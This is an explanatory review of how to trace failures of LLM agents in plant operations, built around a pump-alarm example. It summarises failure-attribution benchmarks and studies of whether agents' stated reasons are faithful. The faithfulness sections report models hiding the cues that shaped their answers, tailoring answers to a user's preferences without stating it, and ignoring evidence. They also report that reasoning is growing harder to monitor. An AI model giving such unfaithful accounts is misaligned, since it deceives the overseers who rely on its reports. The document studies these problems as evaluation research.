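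Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, reduce the need for labels. They collect runs that are known to have failed, without marking the faulty steps, and pass them through an open model to record its internal activity. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so the main patterns in this activity mostly reflect ordinary steps. A step that fits selected patterns poorly gets a high error score S. The software then uses the model's attention, a measure of how much one part of a text draws on another, to pass blame back:

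final score of step i = S_i + γB_i

B_i is the average error score of the later steps that drew on step i, weighted by how much each one drew on it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much B_i counts. In the pump run, a strange-looking flow increase would add to the scores of the steps it relied on, including the retrieval of the manual.

This method found 47.6% of the decisive steps in the automatically generated part of Who&When and 34.5% in the hand-crafted part. The second figure comes from only 29 test runs, about ten of them answered correctly. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used some labelled runs to choose γ and other settings, so the method still needs a few labels.

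Two related methods use other signals. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) learns from successful runs and looks for departures from them. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how likely each action is under a model before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results. An action that became less likely after this training is suspect. On Who&When, this method performs nearly as well as one trained specifically to find errors, but it needs both versions of the model, which most providers of hosted models do not release.

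### Scores by benchmark

The table gives the share of runs in which a program found the exact failing step. "Natural" failures arose while agents worked on their tasks, and researchers inserted the "planted" ones. Each entry in the last column comes from the same test as the score beside it.

| Benchmark | Failures | Tested by | Exact step | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated | 126 natural | Rafi and colleagues | 46.0% | 38.8%, plain prompt |
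| Who&When, automatically generated | Half of the 126 | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6% | 39.7%, best rival |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 58 natural | Rafi and colleagues | 29.1% | 20.7%, best rival |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | Half of the 58 | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 34.5% | 21.8%, best rival |
| Who&When, both parts | 184 natural | Deng and colleagues | 48.9–52.7% | 39.1–43.5%, best rival |
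| Who&When Pro | 300 planted | Deng and colleagues | 76.3–80.3% | 71.7–72.3%, best rival |
| Who&When Pro | 6,257 planted | Duan and colleagues | 88.5%, averaged over agent frameworks | 77.1%, best rival |
| AgentErrata | 303 planted | Bi and colleagues | 28–31% | 2–4%, plain judge |
| TraceElephant | 220 natural | Chen and colleagues | 33.3% | 30.3%, without replay |
| TraceElephant | 218 natural | Duan and colleagues | 27.1% | 23.9%, plain prompt |
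| CatchBench | 126 natural | Duan and colleagues | 37.5% | 34.9%, best rival |
| Retail tasks | 39 natural | Barke and colleagues | 42.7% | 29.9%, plain judge |
| Cloud incidents | 42 natural | Barke and colleagues | 82.5% | 80.2%, plain judge |

Scores from different benchmarks do not show which method is best. In tests by Deng and colleagues, the same model reading the whole record at once found 15.8% of the failing steps in Who&When and 71.7% in Who&When Pro. Changing the benchmark affected the score far more than any improvement in method did. The October and November 2026 studies by Deng, Nguyen-Thanh, Duan and their colleagues also used different models and selections of runs. Newer methods make any ranking even less certain. They include *BLADE* (2026), which checks how agents used the information they received, and *CoLFA* (2026), which organises the record around handovers between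 agents.

Exact-step accuracy may also be stricter than an engineer needs. If an answer within three steps counts as correct, one of the three models Deng and colleagues tested did better reading everything at once (72.8%) than using their graph method (69.0%). But many Who&When runs have ten steps or fewer, so three steps either way covers much of the run. A shortlist is more informative. The top three suggestions from Duan and colleagues' program included the marked step in 77.8% of the CatchBench runs, which would give a maintenance engineer a reasonable place to start.

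These tests used weaker models than the strongest of late 2026, so they do not establish how well those would do. Better models may still not be enough to find the failing step, since Bi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did not consistently beat the much older GPT-4o at this task.

### How much a fuller record helps

Chen and colleagues made the most direct test of whether complete records are worth keeping. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures from three agent systems, with the exact input to every model call, the tool results, the agents' configuration and the system's design. Who&When contains mostly the agents' output, and Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its cases, developers could not reliably find the cause from that output alone.

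They gave an LLM agent different parts of the record and asked it to find the fault.

| Record available | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Everything except the model inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Everything except the configuration and system design | 57% | 23% |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |

This is good evidence for storing the exact text a model received, which Article 12 of the AI Act does not clearly require. Without that text, an investigator can see that the pump agent used a limit of 7.1 but not whether the retrieved page named another pump.

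Replay helped less. Chen and colleagues let the program rerun the system from a suspected step and test a correction, which raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more of the 220 runs. They mostly replayed single steps, so a more thorough search might do better. Step accuracy with replay was 27.6% when the program did not know the right answer to the original task.

Even with a complete record and replay, two thirds of the decisive steps therefore went unfound. Unreliable labels may explain some of these misses. In the first round of labeling, Chen and colleagues' annotators had an agreement score of 0.64 on steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If experts disagree that often, even a perfect investigator could not match every label.

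Early errors are especially hard to find. In one of the three systems, the program found only 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run but 52% of those in the last third. An early planning mistake may cause no visible trouble until much later, when it has influenced many other steps.

Longer runs should make the failing step harder to find. *ReCast* (2026) reports an average of 25.1 candidate steps per run in two of TraceElephant's three systems. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) contains 1,140 natural failures that are, on average, about seven times as long as those in Who&When. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists finding root causes in long runs as an open problem in the field. A plant agent that works through a whole shift would produce a long record of this kind.

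### When two faults share the blame

Nearly all these benchmarks attribute each failure to a single error, although multiple errors are common. Barke and colleagues found at least two failures in 68% of the runs they examined from Magentic-One, the hand-crafted system in Who&When. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) instructs its model to find the "SINGLE most responsible reasoning mistake". *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that several errors can be decisive, but takes the earliest to match the benchmark's labels.

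Suppose the sensor in the pump run had frozen at 3.2 mm/s instead of 5.0. The reading would still have passed with the right manual, because 3.2 is below its limit of 4.5, and with a working sensor, because 6.0 is below the wrong manual's limit of 7.1. Neither step 2 nor step 3 is decisive, since the alarm stays open only if both faults are corrected.

More than one step can also be decisive. Suppose the sensor froze at 5.0 and the wrong manual gave a limit of 5.5. Correcting either fault would now keep the alarm open, so both steps are decisive. The usual rule selects only step 2, because it came first, and leaves out the wrong manual.

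Shapley values can divide the blame between faults by averaging the effect of adding each fault in every possible order. Let v be 1 if the alarm closes and 0 if it stays open. In the 3.2 case, adding the frozen sensor to a run without faults changes v from 0 to 1, while adding it when the manual is already wrong leaves v at 1. The sensor's share is the average of these two effects, ½, and the same calculation gives the manual ½.

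| Frozen reading | Wrong limit | If only the reading is corrected | If only the manual is corrected | Decisive step | Blame: sensor / manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 7.1 | Alarm closes | Alarm stays open | Step 3 | 0 / 1 |
| 3.2 | 7.1 | Alarm closes | Alarm closes | None | ½ / ½ |
| 5.0 | 5.5 | Alarm stays open | Alarm stays open | Steps 2 and 3 | ½ / ½ |

An annotator could still blame step 4 in the 3.2 case, on the grounds that the agent should have checked its evidence before closing the alarm. Under the definition by Chen and colleagues, the failing step would be step 2, because after a reading of 3.2 the agent would have closed the alarm with either manual unless it took another reading. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark of simulated laboratory work, would also place the failure at step 2, because its rule for two causes is to select the earlier one that is enough to cause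 failure by itself. A plant that followed either rule and repaired only the sensor would still have a manual that could lead the agent to close the next justified alarm.

Researchers have begun to allow for failures with several causes. Shah uses Shapley values because testing steps one at a time can count shared blame twice or miss it. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also uses them to allocate responsibility. Who&When Pro accepts more than one answer for some runs, and *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* labels every step that contributed to the failure.

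Shapley values don't show a maintenance engineer how many repairs are needed. The last two rows of the table have the same values, but one repair would have prevented the failure in the last row, while the row above needs two. Rafi and colleagues define a better target for repairs, the smallest set of steps whose correction would make the run succeed. In the 3.2 case, that set contains steps 2 and 3. But they tested their software only on single steps, to match the labels in Who&When, and they concede that it may be less precise when several errors interact.

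A benchmark that allows one label per run cannot accept the correct answer in the 3.2 case, which is to name both faults. A program that found both would have to drop one to be scored, and might keep the one the annotators did not choose. Low scores are therefore partly due to the benchmark's format. High scores are also less reassuring than they look, because a program can earn them without noticing a second fault.

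### Tests on real incidents

None of these benchmarks comes from a factory or a utility. The closest is the set of 42 runs that Barke and colleagues took from Flash, a group of agents that follows troubleshooting guides to diagnose incidents in working cloud services. The 82.5% score is high, but the typical run had only three steps, so guessing would have been right about a third of the time. A plain judge scored 80.2%, a difference of about one run. The result is encouraging for short, well-defined procedures, but it is little evidence that the failing step can be found when an agent handles alarms all day.

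Using any of these scores to predict how a plant investigation would go has a more basic problem. Annotators mostly decided the cause of natural failures by reading the run, so the benchmarks measure agreement with people who saw much the same material. Faults that left no sign in the record, as with the frozen sensor, could easily have gone unlabelled. Planted errors have a known cause, but the results of Duan and colleagues suggest that programs can learn to recognise them without becoming much better at finding real ones.

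Some datasets also leave out faults that matter in a plant. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* excludes runs that failed purely because of infrastructure errors such as timeouts, since the failing step is obvious. That is reasonable for timeouts, which produce an error message, but a frozen sensor or an outdated document library does not produce one.

A convincing test would use real industrial incidents whose causes engineers had established independently, by testing the sensor, inspecting the pump and checking the manual against the nameplate. Investigators and programs would then look for the cause in the agent's record without seeing the engineers' findings. They could name several causes, or answer that the record does not contain the cause. Some would get a bare log, others a full trace, and others the trace with the plant's historian and equipment register, to show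 how much each addition helps. The test should also include successful runs, to check whether investigators and programs report a failing step where there was none.

If investigators with the full trace found most of the confirmed causes, there would be a strong case for prioritizing complete records. If they succeeded only when they also had the historian and the register, a plant would do better to connect its existing data to the trace than to record more about the agent. If they were often confident but blamed the wrong part, the plant would need containment that works before anyone has found the cause.

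## Whether an agent's stated reasons are the real ones

When the record does not show why a failure happened, an investigator may turn to the reason the agent gave. That reason helps only if it is faithful, meaning it names what caused the action. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that models' stated reasons contain information about their behaviour. But models leave out important influences so often that nobody should accept a reason without checking it.

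An agent's stated reason can be unfaithful without any intent to mislead. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes models that settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. In other cases, writing helps a model compute its answer, but the words do not describe the computation. No single test detects every kind of unfaithfulness.

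### How researchers test a reason

| Test | How it would work for the pump agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a cue | Add a note that operators closed all similar alarms. If the agent now closes an alarm it would have left open, check whether its reasoning mentions the note | Influences that nobody thought to plant |
| Edit or cut the reasoning | Change "below the limit" to "above the limit" before the agent acts, and see whether it still closes the alarm | Why the model wrote the original text |
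| Change the evidence | Remove the manual, or replace its limit of 7.1 with 4.5, and run the agent again | Evidence the agent can also get elsewhere |

*Project Ariadne* (2026) sets out the editing test formally. Suppose an agent answers question q after the reasoning steps s₁ to s_n, giving the answer

a = f(q, s₁, …, s_n)

The tester replaces step k with a contradictory step s′_k and lets the agent write the remaining steps again:

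a* = f(q, s₁, …, s′_k, s*_(k+1), …, s*_n)

If the two answers differ consistently over repeated runs, step k probably mattered.

A test that removes the sources an agent cited needs a control, because the agent may do worse simply from having less material. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) compares removing the cited sources with removing the same number of sources that the agent could have retrieved but did not cite. Only the difference between the two results is evidence that the cited sources mattered.

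### What models leave out

Most measurements of whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones use planted cues. In Anthropic's 2025 study of reasoning models, researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed account is not necessarily more honest. These low rates may still have been an improvement on older models, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned cues significantly more often than non-reasoning models.

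Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models. Across 498 questions and 41,832 runs, the acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A plant therefore cannot assume a result for one model holds for another. The figures are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

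These hints appeared in the question, whereas a plant agent gets most of its information from tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this difference on 15 open-weight models. They asked the models for an opinion or advice and included a cue about what the user preferred, such as the user's politics. They used the same wording for the cue whether they put it in the user's message or returned it as the result of a tool call. When an answer matched the user's preference, they checked whether the model's reasoning contained a decision to tailor the answer.

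All 15 models stated this decision less often when the cue came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails than when they received a summary.

Gema and colleagues also calculated how often a cue influenced an answer without any such statement:

unstated influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that state the decision)

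If half of the answers follow the cue and 60% of those state the decision, the unstated influence is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all answers. Unstated influence was 3 to 21 percentage points higher with tool results for every model.

This is a warning for the pump agent, because a long history of closed alarms is a raw cue that arrives through a tool. But the experiment used opinions and a single tool call written in advance, so the rates may differ for equipment. It also set a strict standard, because a model that mentioned the cue still failed unless it said it had decided to follow it.

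Telling the agent to name its sources does not reliably solve the problem. An instruction to attribute every relevant fact and explain its effect narrowed the gap in unstated influence between tools and user messages on seven models but widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because unstated influence increased in the user-message cases. A plant that adds such an instruction should test whether it helps.

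Reading the reasoning also did little to help another model spot the influence. GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 0.71 and 0.73 at detecting tailored answers, where guessing would score 0.5. Access to the reasoning added at most 0.02 to that score, with no clear gain when the cue came from a tool.

### Evidence that reasons are informative

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that planted cues become less useful as models get better at ignoring them. They instead ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. Another model then predicts its verdict on a patient who differs in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

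score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own criteria that an outsider lacks.

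However, 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. The tests also used single yes-or-no questions, so they did not measure how well an agent explains a run of many steps.

Written reasoning should be most informative when the model cannot do the task without it. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) studied this in *Computation, Not Memory* with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, acting as agents that moved files. The agents were not allowed to move locked files. The system sometimes announced that it had switched a file's lock, but not whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from the history.

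On identical prompts, writing out the reasoning cut the share of attempts that broke the rule from 49% to 6% for Qwen3-8B and from 40% to 4% for Qwen3.5-9B. Filler text of the same length had no such effect, which suggests the content of the reasoning mattered.

Mouseli and Moayedi then swapped the reasoning between two histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. With its own reasoning, neither model moved the locked file. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, almost as often as when the file really was unlocked. The models' actions followed the reasoning even when the history contradicted it. However, swapping the reasoning changed little for Qwen3.5-9B if the file's lock had switched since the start.

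The same experiments show how an editing test can mislead. Editing only the statements about the lock changed the action in just one case, probably because the rest of the text still contained the old plan. Cutting the end of the text may also have little effect. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that an agent's preferred action in a simple grid world usually settled well before its reasoning ended, although editing the reasoning could strongly shift that preference.

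Even a clear result shows only that the text caused the action. Suppose the pump agent habitually treats such alarms as harmless, writes "within limits" for that reason, and then acts on what it wrote. Changing the text would change the action, but the text would still omit the habit that led the agent to write it.

The pump decision is also much easier than tracking locks. A model can compare 5.0 with 7.1 without writing anything down, so its sentence about the comparison may not have affected the decision. The written reasoning would probably reveal more if the agent had to combine a dozen maintenance entries to work out which valves were open.

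The range of tasks that need written reasoning is also shrinking. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. They also report that the model can do many more tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind called the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than that of past models, though still legible and informative. Anthropic's internal tests show less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models. None of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, so buyers cannot use their reports to compare models.

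### When the evidence changes

In the newest experiment on capable tool-using agents, *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026), agents answered 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in cells, using data files that contained the answers. Zhang and Li also ran the same agents on three kinds of altered file. One was only reordered and relabelled, one no longer contained the evidence for the right answer, and one supported a different answer.

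Agents built on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 answered 95% of the original questions correctly, but they also answered 83% correctly with no data. When the data supported a different answer, they gave that answer in only 61% of runs. Reordering the data changed the answers no more often than running the agent again.

Zhang and Li counted an answer as grounded in the evidence if the agent was right on the original data, changed its answer or flagged the problem when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. Only 41% of the Claude agents' answers passed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered every original question correctly, but 33% of its answers passed.

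The agents sometimes noticed a problem and did not act on it. When the evidence was missing, they reported in 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, but still gave the original answer in 84% of those runs. One agent noted that the data did not include the gene PECAM1 and chose PECAM1 anyway.

Prior knowledge seems to be a major reason some runs did not follow reversed evidence. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with codes on ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. A pump agent could similarly rely on typical vibration limits it learned in training while citing the plant's own manual.

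The questions also forced agents to choose an answer, which exaggerates the problem for an agent that can escalate to a person. Adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" more than halved the credit agents earned for the original answer after the evidence was removed. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), an agent trained to seek evidence did better. It responded correctly to 92% of paraphrases, which should not change the answer, and to 69% of edits that should change it.

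Zhang and Li also show why the record of a single run is not enough to determine whether an agent's stated reasons are the real ones. Two agents could produce the same reasoning, tool calls and answer on the original data, while only one would change its answer if the data changed. Nobody could tell them apart without running them again on changed data.

One remedy is to make the agent's decision depend on its stated reason. In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), models first produced an intermediate structure and then an answer that was supposed to depend on it. Passing the structure through a tool call nearly eliminated the gap between structure and answer across eight models and four datasets. In the pump's case, the agent could submit the reading and the limit to a small program that compares them and decides whether the alarm may close. The agent could still submit the wrong numbers.

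### What a plant can see

Many plants will never see the reasoning that these studies examine.

| Where the model runs | What the customer can see |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's service | A summary of the reasoning, or nothing |
| OpenAI's service | A summary at most |
| The plant's own servers, with an open-weight model | The full text, if the plant's software keeps it |

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no display setting returns the raw reasoning. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but on Claude 5 and later models they must request it. An older Anthropic page, *extended thinking*, told customers who needed the full text of Claude 4 models' reasoning to contact the company's sales team.

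OpenAI does not show reasoning tokens through its programming interface either. It returns them in an opaque or encrypted form that the model can use to continue its work but the customer cannot read. Developers can request summaries, but these may fail. JD42 reported on OpenAI's developer forum that one setting had stopped returning any text (*'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*). A plant that relies on summaries should therefore have its software flag empty ones.

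Open-weight models give a plant more access to the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks developers who host the company's open-weight models to return that reasoning unless a request excludes it.

Outside evaluators sometimes see more of a model's reasoning than customers do. Davies and Bearman report that several developers shared raw reasoning with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, under agreed terms. An accident investigator would need a similar agreement, preferably in place before an accident happens.

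A summary of an agent's reasoning can leave out more information, and so can the short justification in its final answer. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Keywords are a crude measure, but a gap this large suggests that the part customers can read may omit much of the full reasoning.

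Asking an agent to write out its reasoning in its answer may not work. Anthropic warns that several of its models might refuse requests for their internal reasoning. A field that asks for a one-line reason may be acceptable, but the plant should check this before relying on it for records.

### Faithful and still wrong

Even perfect access would not guarantee that a stated reason is true. The pump agent's "within limits" could faithfully report a false belief. The table uses two invented sentences to show the difference between faithfulness and correctness. The last two rows assume that the sensor works, the manual is right and the pump is healthy.

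| Stated reason | What drove the action | Faithful? | Correct about the plant? | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5.0 is below 7.1" | The comparison | Yes | No | The sensor and the document library |
| "5.0 is below 7.1" | A habit of closing similar alarms | No | No | The sensor, the library and the agent |
| "3.0 is below 4.5" | A habit of closing similar alarms | No | Yes | The agent |
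| "3.0 is below 4.5" | The comparison | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

The third row is the easiest to overlook because the action and the stated facts are both right. But the agent would close the next alarm too, even if the pump were failing.

Checking a reason against the agent's own evidence does not show that the reason is correct either. Khatchadourian proposes measuring the share of an output's checkable claims that the retained evidence supports. The pump agent's sentence would score 100% because the record contains both of its numbers, even though both were wrong for this pump.

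A belief can also be correct at first and become false later. Mouseli and Moayedi gave Qwen3-8B its own accurate notes that a file was unlocked, then announced that the lock had switched. Without fresh reasoning, the model moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 when its notes were removed. When it kept the notes but reasoned afresh, it moved the file in 21 cases. An agent that notes "vibration normal" at the start of a shift could similarly rely on that note hours later, after the vibration has changed.

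### What this means for the three views

Even a complete record of one run cannot show whether the agent's stated reason is the real one, so engineers who favour complete records need to store enough to rerun the agent with changed inputs.

Recorded reasons are still worth keeping as leads to check against the logged actions, the plant's data and reruns. Until investigators finish those checks, an incident report should present the pump agent's sentence as the agent's account, not as the cause. Investigators also should not rule out an influence, such as the history of closed alarms, just because the agent did not mention it.

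The case for containment holds whether or not an agent's stated reasons are the real ones, and some of these results strengthen it. If an agent acts on its written reasoning, an error in that text can lead directly to a bad command. Even correct facts may not prevent a bad command. When Mouseli and Moayedi gave their agents an accurate table of every lock in place of reasoning, 32% of Qwen3-8B's attempts and 16% of Qwen3.5-9B's still broke the rule.

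### A test for one deployment

A plant can settle the question for its own agent by changing the evidence in recorded cases. It needs only the agent's inputs and actions, so the test works even if the provider hides the reasoning. Commands must go to a simulator. For alarms that the pump agent closed because a reading was "below the manual's limit", the plant would run four versions of each case:

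| Change | Expected result if the stated reason is real |
|---|---|
| Reorder the documents without changing their content | The alarm still closes |
| Lower the manual's limit to less than the reading | The alarm stays open |
| Remove the manual | The agent looks for another source or asks a person |
| Remove the history of similar alarms | The alarm still closes |

If the agent leaves alarms open when the history is removed, its stated reason is incomplete. The plant should also remove an unrelated document as a control, and change every copy of the limit, including any in the agent's notes. During development, one of Zhang and Li's agents discovered an edit because an old file name was hidden in the data.

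A good result proves more when the plant tests more cases. If the plant lowers the limit in 100 separate cases and the agent leaves every alarm open, its error rate is unlikely to be above roughly 3%. This holds only for similar alarms and the model tested, so the plant has to repeat the test after the provider changes the model.

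## Whether explanations help people diagnose faults

Even if a plant has confirmed that its agent's stated reasons are real, those reasons are useful only if they help people find faults faster or more accurately. In experiments, explanations help most clearly when people can quickly check them against something they can see. Otherwise, people often agree with the system more but get no better at catching its mistakes. Very little of this evidence comes from process control, and none comes from LLM agents in live plants.

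### Factory workers and radiologists

The strongest industrial result comes from an image-checking system, not an agent. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, had 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, within 35 minutes. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI system's quality score. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap marking possible defects. In a second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with or without a heatmap.

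| Measure | Workers: score only | Workers: with heatmap | Radiologists: score only | Radiologists: with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (average of the scores on faulty and faultless images) | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
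| Typical time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | 10.7 s | 10.3 s |

The workers with heatmaps caught more defects and more of the AI's mistakes, and took no longer. The radiologists with heatmaps were also more accurate overall, but they didn't find more lesions, and they overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes. Their accuracy improved mostly because they agreed more often with a system that was usually right. The figures for overruling the AI's mistakes are the least certain, because its published accuracy implies only about five mistakes in each set of images.

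The two groups may have differed because a worker could compare the highlighted spot with the faultless board and see at once that a component was missing, whereas a radiologist looking at a highlighted shadow still had to decide what it was. But the factory's AI was also more accurate than the medical one, and the experiments did not test which difference mattered.

The pump agent's explanation, "5.0 is below 7.1", leaves the operator in a position more like the radiologist's, because it doesn't help the operator check either number. A graph of the vibration over the past few hours would be closer to the factory heatmap, because the operator could see the flat line.

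### Trust, agreement and correct diagnosis

Studies of explanations often merge three outcomes: how reliable people believe the system to be (trust), how often they accept its verdict (agreement), and whether they name the real fault (correct diagnosis). An explanation can raise trust and agreement without improving diagnosis.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows that explanations made people agree with advice more often. The share of correct advice they followed rose from 69.9% to 74.6%, and the share of wrong advice they overruled went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change well within chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

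Whether such a change improves overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right:

accuracy = p × F + (1 − p) × O

Here p is the share of the AI's verdicts that are correct, F is the share of correct verdicts that people follow, and O is the share of wrong ones they overrule. Suppose the radiologists' F and O did not change with p. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the heatmaps would raise the radiologists' accuracy from 70.9% to 79.0%. If it were right only 30% of the time, they would lower it from 62.1% to 60.2%. The heatmaps would make no difference to accuracy if the AI were right about 42% of the time.

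A failed run is much more likely than an ordinary one to contain a wrong verdict, so a plant that tests explanations only during normal operation could see a benefit that disappears when it investigates an accident.

People can also give up correct answers. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. They switched 48% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and 34% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong.

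One reason may be that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of judging its content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reviews experiments that found this, including one in neuroradiology where detailed, fluent text from GPT-4 encouraged people to defer to wrong recommendations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier research that found people also tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining their accuracy or logic. The pump agent's sentence is short, but it contains two measurements and refers to a manual, so it looks as if somebody has checked it.

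*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends making users do some of the checking, for example by asking them why the recommendation might be wrong. For the pump, the software could require the operator to enter the model number from the nameplate before closing the alarm. That would expose the wrong manual, but it would take too long for every alarm.

Other studies found that explanations had no effect or a clear benefit. Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, tested a decision aid for maintenance. Showing its rationale had no significant effect on how well people judged the equipment's state, or on their reliance, trust or workload. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), explanations improved performance, understanding and trust in optimisation tasks without increasing mental effort. A literature review, *Trust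 and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, found similarly mixed results across 20 papers. Giving people several explanations at once can also add to their mental load, according to the review. Results from one task are therefore weak evidence about another.

### Engineers debugging agents

Three small studies from 2026 asked people to find out what had gone wrong in a coding agent's run. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues) compared an agent's ordinary log with a diagram of its steps. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi) compared a raw trace, a trace with a chatbot's explanation, and a structured report with a diagram, a stated cause and suggested fixes. *AgentStepper* compared logs with a debugger that shows each step and the changes it made to files.

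| Study | People | Comparison | Correct answers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 20 users of coding agents | Log / diagram | 76% / 95% | 99.7 s / 44.0 s |
| Joshi, technical staff | 10 | Raw trace / chatbot / report | 42% / 68% / 89% | 8.4 / 5.2 / 3.0 min |
| Joshi, non-technical staff | 10 | Raw trace / chatbot / report | 18% / 52% / 76% | 12.8 / 7.1 / 4.2 min |
| *AgentStepper* | 11 students and doctoral candidates | Log / debugger | 17% / 60% | Limit of 12 min per bug |

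Better presentation clearly helped in these tests, but they don't show that an agent's reasons help, because Yan and colleagues mainly changed the layout of the record. They also used multiple-choice questions, so the right answer was always on the screen, whereas a maintenance engineer has to think of it. Developers they interviewed beforehand doubted summaries written by the agent and preferred a record of observable actions.

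Joshi's study is closer to a test of explanations. Technical participants' confidence rose from 3.2 out of 7 with the raw trace to 6.1 with the report, and their accuracy rose too. However, each person saw only one failure in each format. The study also does not report what happened when the explanation was wrong. The classifier that supplied the causes got six of 32 failures wrong, and the reports on those failures would have shown a wrong cause with a diagram and a list of fixes.

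In *AgentStepper*, the debugger barely improved people's understanding of what an agent had done. The median score on questions about a run was 67% with the debugger and 64% with logs. The debugger seemed to help people much more with finding bugs. In one case, a tool had reported success without applying the agent's change to the code. The log contained the success message, while the debugger also showed that the file had not changed.

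With that bug, as with the pump's frozen sensor, a false report entered the run, and only a separate check of the real state could expose it. This is a reason to connect the agent's trace to the plant's own data before working on better-written explanations. The evidence is thin, though. On each bug, one of six people succeeded with logs and three of five with the debugger. If the debugger made no difference, a lead at least that large would still occur by chance on a given bug about one time in five.

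### Alarm floods and reading time

The most relevant evidence on control rooms comes from *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), which compared four groups in a simulated formaldehyde plant, with 87 participants in total, mostly chemical engineering students. The first group had paper procedures and unfiltered alarms. The second also had alarm prioritisation, the third added on-screen procedures, and the fourth added an AI system that detected the fault early, described its likely consequences and listed the steps to recover.

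In two scenarios with few alarms, people with the AI system reacted and recovered faster than the third group. In the third scenario, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms and threatened to overheat the reactor. Alarm prioritisation reduced errors in this scenario, but the AI system made no significant difference to them. With only 21 to 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the AI. It also tested the AI's advice and explanations together, so the effect of the explanations alone is unknown.

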